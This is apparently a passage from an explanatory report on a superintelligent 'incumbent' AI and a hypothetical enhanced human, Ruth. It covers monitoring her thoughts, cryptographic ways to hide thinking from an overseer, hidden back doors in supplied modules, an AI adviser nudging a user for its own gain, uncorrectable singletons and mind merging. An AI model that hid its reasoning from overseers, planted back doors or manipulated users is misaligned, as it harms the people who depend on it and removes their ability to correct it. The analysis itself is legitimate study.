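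But there are limits to what it can learn from a record of her thoughts. Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. It follows that even a superintelligence has no general method for telling whether an arbitrary program will ever do a particular forbidden thing. The incumbent can partly avoid this problem by judging Ruth's requests instead of predicting her thoughts, much as an operating system can refuse to delete a file without understanding the program that requested it. This works well for lasers, but less well if she asks to build an engine with a hidden second use.

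Tyler compares the contest between companies and competition regulators to codebreaking, with surveillance on one side and encryption and misdirection on the other. The regulators have not done too badly so far, but they have never faced a superintelligence. In Ruth's case, both sides would be superintelligent. Bostrom noted that cryptography might make strong central control harder. Cryptographers can already compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, so Ruth might be able to think in a form that the computer's owner can't read. The incumbent could refuse to run any mind it couldn't read, but then nobody under its rule would have private thoughts.

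Supervision also uses computing power. Eugen Leitl once estimated that it would take 90% of all resources, or nine units of supervision for every unit that people use. If one unit were enough, the incumbent would need half of all resources, and if a tenth of a unit were enough, it would need about 9%. Nobody knows which figure is closest. The incumbent would also have to watch for conspiracies, and 8.2 billion people can form about 34 billion billion pairs.

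A head start is therefore not enough, since it disappears if Ruth reaches the same ceiling. Owning the infrastructure is a more lasting advantage. It is probably enough to control one person or a small group, as long as every powerful computer within reach belongs to the incumbent or contains its monitors. If Ruth gets a computer of her own that the incumbent can't inspect, she can prepare in secret, and the incumbent may not find out until she acts. An incumbent that never inspected her computer, out of respect for her property, would be giving up its best protection.

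### What if the guardian goes wrong?

No outside power can correct a single guardian. Bostrom thought good enough surveillance and mind control might make such a singleton stable forever, in which case its mistakes could be permanent.

Yudkowsky himself listed several objections to the Sysop. Perhaps no single entity can be trusted with so much power, or it is unsafe for everyone to depend on one system. The frustration of people who hate living under a Sysop might also outweigh the suffering in hell polises. He treated these objections as factual claims. If any of them were true, he argued, a friendly AI would discover it and set up several independent civilizations instead. This answer is partly circular, because people would be relying on the AI's judgement to decide whether they should rely on its judgement.

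Yudkowsky also argued that people fear power because humans evolved a tendency to abuse it, and that an AI need not share that tendency. He may be right, but an AI guardian can also fail through error. By 2008 Yudkowsky wanted a guarantee that an AI's values would survive a billion successive changes to its own design. If each change has even a one in a billion chance of damaging those values, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the billion changes does so. To keep that chance below 1%, the risk per change must be less than about one in 100 billion.

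Several guardians could check one another. If three guardians vote and each has an independent 10% chance of going wrong, a majority goes wrong only 2.8% of the time. But guardians of the same design might share a fault and fail together, while very different guardians might become rivals.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard raised a different objection in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), that Yudkowsky's plan neglected the political process. Politics would at least give people a chance to argue about the rules before a guardian enforced them. To correct the guardian later, they would need some power over it.

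### Can a person be free by permission?

Suppose the guardian never fails, and Ruth enhances herself for a thousand years without ever being refused. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, would still call her unfree. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one agent dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never does. Ruth would be like a pet that can run all over the house only because its kind owner allows it.

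Sparrow thinks that a government's power over its citizens is compatible with their freedom only if the government has to justify itself to them and they can check it when they are not convinced, in the last resort by overthrowing it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so even a friendly one would be a master. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, people should reconsider whether to research AI at all.

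Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument would also apply to God, who, if God exists, could interfere in anyone's choices and could not be overthrown. It would follow that everyone who values freedom should hope that God does not exist. Anyone who hopes the opposite must reject one of Sparrow's premises. This is a good test of whether people object to all unchecked power. But many believers accept God's power because they think God cannot go wrong, and nobody has comparable grounds for confidence in a machine.

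Sparrow's advice comes too late for Ruth, but unlike a pet, she can become more capable. If she becomes strong enough to resist the incumbent, it no longer dominates her, but she is then by definition a rival. If Sparrow is right about freedom, the incumbent can't make Ruth fully free and also prevent her from becoming a rival.

Democracies deal with a similar problem by dividing the power to resist, so that no citizen can overthrow the government alone but most of them together can. An incumbent that wanted people to be free could create the same balance by limiting its own share of resources. The table assumes that people own equal shares of the rest and that the side with more resources wins.

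| Incumbent's share of all resources | People who must unite to match it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 billion (11%) |
| 20% | 2.1 billion (25%) |
| One third | 4.1 billion (50%) |
| Half | 8.2 billion (everyone) |
| More than half | Impossible |

If the incumbent held a third of all resources and people shared the rest equally, it would have ten times as much as a 5% minority, but a united majority could remove it. It could spend at most half a unit of computing on supervision for every unit that people used, so supervision would have to take far less computing than Leitl thought. The incumbent would also have to let people inspect it and control some of the infrastructure themselves. Otherwise, it could switch off a majority that turned against it. If most people wanted the right to do anything with their own computers, they could remove the incumbent even though it was keeping them from building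 hell polises.

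## Would enhanced people merge with the dominant intelligence instead of competing with it?

Limits on enhancement and balances of power apply only if Ruth and the incumbent stay separate agents. If they merged, they would no longer compete with each other. Some people who make brain implants expect humans to merge with AI, and a few present this as humanity's best hope.

Most enhanced people would probably not merge with the dominant intelligence, because it would gain almost nothing from them. They are much more likely to become dependent on it, since they would become more capable each time they relied on it more. People could also merge with one another, which would make a rival more likely.

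### Peers or parts

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), listed four possible futures for humans in a world with superintelligent machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. In isolation, the two groups have little or no contact, perhaps because one of them lives in a virtual world. Chalmers thought many people would dislike missing the progress made elsewhere. In inferiority, people live alongside the machines as lesser beings. He doubted this would work, because the machines would think enormously faster, and feared it would make human lives much less significant. He preferred integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. He expected that they would eventually have to give up their biological brains to match the machines.

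His argument about speed is not very strong, because a Sysop that thinks a million times faster than its citizens could still look after them well. Chalmers allowed that being inferior to the machines might be more attractive if they valued human happiness above everything else, but he still thought it much better to be their peers.

A person can integrate into a world of superintelligences, in Chalmers's sense, without merging with another mind. If Ruth became the incumbent's equal, she would be fully integrated and also ideally placed to be its rival. To be absorbed, she would have to share the incumbent's goals, depend on it for her thinking, or fuse with it.

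### Sharing the incumbent's goals

Two of the singletons Bostrom described form by agreement, one through shared values and the other through a common moral code. The code has to be demanding enough to get the whole of society to pursue goals in a coordinated way. If it only forbade violence, Ruth and the incumbent could both obey it and still race each other to Jupiter.

Two minds can act as one only if they want the same things to happen, whoever brings them about. If Ruth and the incumbent each want to run the Solar System, they share an ambition but are in direct conflict. Even if they do want the same things, they might disagree about facts. If both want to end suffering but only Ruth believes that simple programs can suffer, she might try to shut down half of the incumbent's computers.

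Ruth and the incumbent would both gain from real agreement, since they could avoid arms races and a wasteful race to settle space. But Ruth would keep all her computers and abilities, so if she changed her mind, even a thousand years later, she would immediately be a rival again. A cautious incumbent might welcome her agreement but still prefer her to depend on the incumbent.

### Thinking with borrowed parts

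Suppose the incumbent offers Ruth a better memory, then a planning module, then time on its own computers. Each upgrade makes her more capable, and she accepts them all. After fifty upgrades, 99% of her thinking happens in parts that the incumbent designed or runs.

Philosophers have discussed a milder version of this. Erler and Müller describe proposals for a moral adviser, an AI that would take a person's own stated values and use its superior abilities to work out what they imply. The person would be less in charge than she seems, because stated values, including Ruth's, are vague, and whoever works out their implications makes many of the real decisions. Other philosophers would prefer an AI that questions people as Socrates did and leaves the conclusions to them. That would protect Ruth's independence better, but it would be slower, and she may be competing with people who don't wait.

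Erler and Müller want such advisers to justify every recommendation in detail. This is a good rule while the user can follow the reasoning. Once the adviser is much more intelligent than she is, it can either give only advice she can check or give better advice that she has to take on trust.

They also warn that a company might design its adviser to nudge users towards choices that benefit the company. If nudges from the incumbent's planning module cost Ruth just 1% of her wealth each year, after 500 years she would have less than 1% of what she would otherwise have had. She might not notice the loss. If her returns normally varied by 20 percentage points from year to year, she would need about 1,600 years of records to distinguish it from bad luck with reasonable confidence, even if she knew what an unbiased module would have earned. By then she would have about a ten-millionth of the wealth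 she would otherwise have had.

Ruth could do most of her thinking with parts that came from the incumbent and still not depend on it, if it can't take them back. A physicist who uses calculus all day doesn't depend on Newton. If the incumbent gives Ruth a design that she understands and can run on her own computer, the design is hers. But the incumbent can take back any computers it rents to her. If she has one unit of computing power and rents 99 more, she could be superintelligent for centuries without ever being able to oppose the incumbent, because it could cut her back to one unit as soon as it stopped approving of her.

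A part that she owns but doesn't understand is a harder case. In 1984 the programmer Ken Thompson described how to hide a back door in a compiler, the tool that turns a program into machine code, without leaving a trace in the program's text. A superintelligence could presumably hide things better.

A reasonable test of Ruth's independence is whether she could both resist the incumbent with whatever she had left after it withdrew everything it could, and tell if the parts it had supplied started serving its aims instead of hers. By this test, she could lose her independence without any dramatic event, and without the incumbent intending it, if a kind incumbent kept giving her the help she asked for.

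### Joining two minds

*Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) describes how two people's minds might merge into one. Sotala and Valpola begin with the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. When surgeons cut it, the patient seems to end up with two minds, each with its own knowledge and attention. Sotala and Valpola reason that linking two people's brains with a similar number of fibres, or at least with millions, should have the reverse effect.

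One drawback of directly linking two people's brains is that they would probably share a single stream of attention, since a brain apparently can't support several. Another is that if surgeons later removed the link, neither person could draw on what the other knew.

Sotala and Valpola therefore prefer to give each person an exocortex, an artificial extension that works like another region of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The process would go roughly like this:

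1. Electrodes connect the exocortex to the person's brain.
2. Over days, or more likely months or years, the brain and the device learn what each other's signals mean.
3. Memories and skills gradually spread into the device, much as the brain already moves memories from one region to another.
4. Two people link their devices, and each can then use the other's knowledge while keeping a separate stream of attention.

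An exocortex would become part of the mind through what neuroscientists call biased competition. Each region of the cortex has several possible interpretations of its input, and signals from other regions strengthen some of them over others. The interpretation with the most support wins, so the whole brain tends to settle on the same object or event. An exocortex that followed this rule and had enough connections could also influence which interpretation wins. Some evidence suggests that the cortex could learn to use one. When researchers rerouted nerves from the eyes of young animals to the region that normally handles hearing, that region learned to represent what the animals saw.

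Uploads could connect their minds without surgery. If Ruth and Omar run on the same computer, connecting a simulated neuron in her mind to one in his might be no different from connecting two of her own.

People would have practical reasons to merge. An economist and a physicist might each know half of an important idea without realizing the other half exists. They could discover it in conversation only if they knew what to ask, but a merged mind might notice the connection at once. Merging could also stop members of a group from leaving the work to others, because they would no longer be separate people.

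There are also good reasons to stay apart. Ruth might be ashamed of some memories, or hold secrets that belong to her friends. Two minds might discover after joining that they agreed only in general terms. Sotala and Valpola give the example of two communists who turn out to be a Leninist and a Maoist. Someone might build a deliberately flawed mind and send it to join an enemy. Many people would also refuse because they want to remain themselves, although Ruth could send a copy to join while she stayed as she was.

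Sotala and Valpola think competition could make this reluctance less common. If joined minds are better workers, and uploads who earn more can afford more copies, minds that care little about staying separate might come to dominate. Sotala and Valpola compare the result to bacteria, which readily take genes from one another with no attachment to a genetic identity.

People could also merge with one another, without the incumbent. They would find this easier than merging with the incumbent, because two uploads share the organization of the human cortex, which the proposal relies on, and the incumbent may have nothing similar. A merged group would also be a much more dangerous opponent than an ordinary coalition, since the incumbent couldn't bribe its members one at a time. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* similarly argues that groups of related uploads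 might become so closely united that members would sacrifice themselves for the whole. Shulman thought such groups could help solve global coordination problems, but could also override human values.

Under biased competition, the side with more support wins, so if Ruth did join the incumbent, her influence would depend on their relative sizes. If the incumbent had half the planets and Ruth had one person's share of the rest, her support would count for about one part in eight billion. Her preferences would decide only questions on which the rest of the mind was almost evenly divided.

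Joined minds would also upset any system of equal shares or votes. If Ruth and Omar share all their memories but attend to different things, they might deserve either one vote or two. The philosopher Jeff Sebo notes in *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds* that people's present ideas about what they owe one another are highly individualistic. Yudkowsky's one-time division of matter would still work fairly well after a merger, because the joined mind would own both shares.

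### What the implants do so far

Enthusiasm for merging with AI was strong in 2025 and 2026. In December 2025 Max Hodak, a co-founder of Elon Musk's company Neuralink, agreed with an interviewer in *Max Hodak (co-founder Neuralink)* (2025) that brains and AI work more alike than people first believed. A month later the AI company OpenAI announced that it was backing Merge Labs, a new company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives the company's long-term mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". Altman had described a merge as the best-case scenario in 2017, according to *OpenAI invests in Sam Altman’s brain computer interface startup Merge Labs*.

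Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reported that investors expected AI to become so advanced that people would be willing, and might even feel compelled, to augment their brains. According to The News International's *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (2026), Musk said in June that Neuralink could one day give people "superhuman cybernetic abilities".

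In September 2026, the inventor Ray Kurzweil joined Subsense, a company developing a brain interface that uses nanoparticles. He has long predicted that technology will let humans go beyond their biological brains. According to Fortune's *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026), Kurzweil called phones and other external devices a barrier that slows people's access to AI, and wanted to merge the smartphone with the brain.

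The devices are impressive, but they do something much more modest than merge a person with an AI. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received Neuralink's first implant in January 2024. It lets him move a cursor by thought and play chess on a laptop. In *The Merge*, Vance describes Arbaugh as having AI fused into his brain, which overstates what the implant does.

By October 2026 Neuralink had connected its implant to Grok, an AI agent made by another of Elon Musk's companies. A man who can no longer move or speak because of the nerve disease ALS could imagine saying "Hey, Neuralink" followed by a task, and Grok would carry it out on his computer. The Russian technology site iXBT reported this in *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026). In the first week, one participant in Neuralink's speech trial produced 75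 words a minute with 5.8% errors. That is a large gain for someone who can't speak, but still less than half the speed of ordinary conversation.

The man and the agent, Grok, remain two systems that exchange words much as they would through a keyboard. If this resembles any kind of absorption, it is dependence, since he decides what he wants and relies on Grok to do the rest.

Brain implants are still far slower than the rates Musk has forecast. In Fridman's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, from August 2024, he expected implants to transmit 100 and then 1,000 bits per second, and thought they might reach a million within five years. In October 2026, Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits per second. To reach a million by August 2029, the rate would have to double about every two months. The company's 2021 chip recorded from 1,024 electrodes, while the corpus callosum, which connects the brain's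 two hemispheres, has about 200,000 times as many fibres.

More than 30 people had Neuralink implants by late November 2026, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration had just allowed the company to begin a larger trial, but Silverman (2026) notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant was still experimental. A superintelligence could probably build far better implants, but today's devices offer no evidence about whether people who joined their minds to it would keep any say in what it did.

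### Would the person survive?

Ruth's willingness to merge may depend on whether she expects to survive it. Kurzweil compares a person to the pattern water makes as it flows past rocks, which lasts even though the water constantly changes. If he is right, Ruth can survive any change of material that preserves her pattern.

The philosopher Susan Schneider disagrees. In an extract from her book *Artificial You* in Nautilus, she argues from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan, who has a brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up in the new body, but after the scan he is still in the scanner with his tumour. Jake and the android have the same pattern but are two people, so Schneider concludes that having the right pattern can't be enough to make someone Jake. She suggests that being Jake also requires following a continuous path through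 space and time, which the android doesn't do. She told Nautilus separately that uploading would be "not a route to digital immortality but suicide".

Chalmers thinks a slower method has a better chance. Tiny robots attach themselves to Dave's neurons, learn to imitate them, and take their place one at a time. Suppose they replace 1% of his brain each month for 100 months, and every new part behaves exactly like the old one. The argument that Dave survives has two premises:

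1. At the end of each month, he is the same person as he was at the start of it.
2. If that is true of every month, he is the same person after 100 months as he was at the beginning.

The second is hard to reject. Anyone who rejects the first has to say that replacing 1% of a brain can kill someone or, if the robots work in smaller steps, that even replacing one neuron can. Neurons die all the time, and people don't usually think this kills them.

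An equally natural argument supports the opposite view. If a scanner copies Dave without harming him, most people would say that the original is Dave and the copy is someone new. But then it is hard to see how destroying the original could turn the copy into Dave. Chalmers thinks the best reply is that Dave survives as both the original and the copy, like a river that divides. He is fairly confident that people would survive gradual uploading, but unsure whether they would survive a scan that destroys the brain.

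Other philosophers are just as divided. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey about a machine that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. About 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31% that the person dies. In *Aspects of Mind Uploading* (2021), Olle Häggström reviewed these questions and found it "as unclear as ever" whether people should pursue uploading.

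Gradual replacement inside the skull seems to meet Schneider's demand for a continuous path. She would still worry that microchips might not support consciousness, in which case Dave would slowly become a machine that only acted like him. But she told Horgan in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?* that augmented intelligence is desirable, and she expected researchers to eventually find out whether chips can be conscious.

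Chalmers's argument doesn't apply to merging with a superintelligence, because it requires every new part to behave exactly like the one it replaces, and the purpose of merging is to think differently. If each month's changes preserved 99% of what Ruth cares about, about 37% would remain after 100 months and less than 1% after 500. She might be the same person throughout, as an old woman is the same person as the girl she was, and still end up wanting almost nothing that she wanted at the start.

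A rival needs only goals and the means to pursue them, so whether an enhanced person keeps her goals after merging matters more here than whether she keeps her identity. If the merger preserves her identity but replaces her goals, the dominant intelligence has one fewer possible rival.

People's beliefs about survival would affect how many merged. Those who agreed with Schneider would mostly stay out, and so remain possible rivals. But Schneider notes that people who think the self is an illusion might enhance themselves anyway, because they want the universe to contain more superintelligence.

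### What the incumbent would gain

Some people see a merger as the natural next step in evolution. Tyler describes the idea that all living things will become part of one organism that directs its own evolution. Cells joined to form animals and insects joined to form colonies, and he thinks human civilization is on much the same path. He regards the present, with no world government and companies that compete blindly, as the dark ages of cooperation.

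The comparison doesn't help Ruth much. Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, and the insects in a colony are usually close relatives, so they have evolved to work together. Ruth and the incumbent have no such connection. And if the first superintelligence blocks all its competitors, as Tyler expects, the resulting organism need not contain any human minds.

A closer parallel is the mitochondrion, the part of a cell that supplies most of its energy. Its ancestor was a free-living bacterium that began living inside another cell more than a billion years ago. These two different kinds of organism merged successfully because each had something the other lacked. Even so, the human mitochondrion has kept only 37 genes, far fewer than any free-living bacterium.

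A human mind has much less to offer a mature superintelligence. The incumbent might want several things from Ruth, but it could get all of them without merging with her.

| What the incumbent might want | How it could get it without merging |
|---|---|
| Her matter and energy | Buy them from her |
| Her memories and skills | Ask for a copy |
| Protection against her | Limit what she can do, or rent her most of her computers |
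| A second opinion | Keep her separate, so that she doesn't share its mistakes |
| Her happiness | Give her whatever makes her happy |

Merging would also put the incumbent at some risk. The incumbent would pursue its own goals a little less well if Ruth's values influenced the merged system, and if they didn't, she would have given up her independence for nothing. Before she joined, the incumbent would also have to make sure that nobody had built a hidden flaw into her.

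An incumbent that cared about people might still accept anyone who sincerely wanted to join, as a kindness. Large numbers of people could then merge into it without being threatened or tricked. Suppose it held half the planets and everyone else held equal shares of the rest. If 90% of people joined and brought their shares, it would have 19 times as many planets as everyone else combined. The remaining 820 million people could no longer match it by forming a coalition, so absorption can remove the most plausible kind of rival even if many people don't join.

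We can't safely assume that enhanced people would literally merge with the dominant intelligence, because both sides would have to be willing and the machine would have to be able to accommodate a human mind. They could more easily become dependent on it, since that requires only that it sell useful things they want.

### Merger by bargain

Ruth and the incumbent could also become a single power by keeping their different goals but agreeing to act as if they were one agent.

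Suppose Ruth wants as many happy people as possible and controls 10 units of matter, while the incumbent wants as many proofs as possible and controls 90. If each uses its own matter separately, Ruth gets 10 units of happiness and the incumbent gets 90 units of proofs. They could instead create happy mathematicians, who produce 80% as much happiness per unit of matter as ordinary happy people and 80% as many proofs as proving machines. If they pool their matter and use 50 units for mathematicians and 50 for proving machines, the incumbent still gets 90 units of proofs, and Ruth gets 40 units of happiness instead of 10.

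The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 what such a joint agent has to look like. If it meets the usual standards of rational choice and respects every preference that the two parties share, it must act as though it were maximizing

w × (value to Ruth) + (1 − w) × (value to the incumbent)

Here w, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight given to Ruth's goals. The parties have to bargain over w, and the result depends on what each could do if the talks failed. Suppose Ruth has a tenth of the total strength, a war would destroy 20 of the 100 units, and each side's chance of winning the remaining 80 equals its share of the strength. Ruth could then expect 8 units from a war, and the incumbent 72. If they avoid war and split the 20 units saved evenly, Ruth gets 18 units and the incumbent gets 82.

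If Ruth has only a billionth of the incumbent's strength and can't do any noticeable damage, the incumbent gains almost nothing from peace with her and has no selfish reason to give her anything. This kind of bargaining is therefore open mainly to people who are, or could soon become, rivals.

The two would also need a way to make sure they both kept their promises. They could design a new mind with the agreed goals, inspect it together, and transfer their resources to it 1% at a time, so that neither could gain much by cheating at any one step. Ruth would have to be able to check the design herself. If she relied on the incumbent's modules to read it, they could mislead her in the incumbent's favor.

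Once the transfer was complete, neither side could withdraw, and everyone else would face a single power. Ruth would no longer be an independent agent, but the world would contain more of what she wanted than if she had never been strong enough to bargain. Her share would depend on her strength when they signed, so she would have a reason to delay the talks while she was still catching up, and the incumbent would have a reason to settle early.
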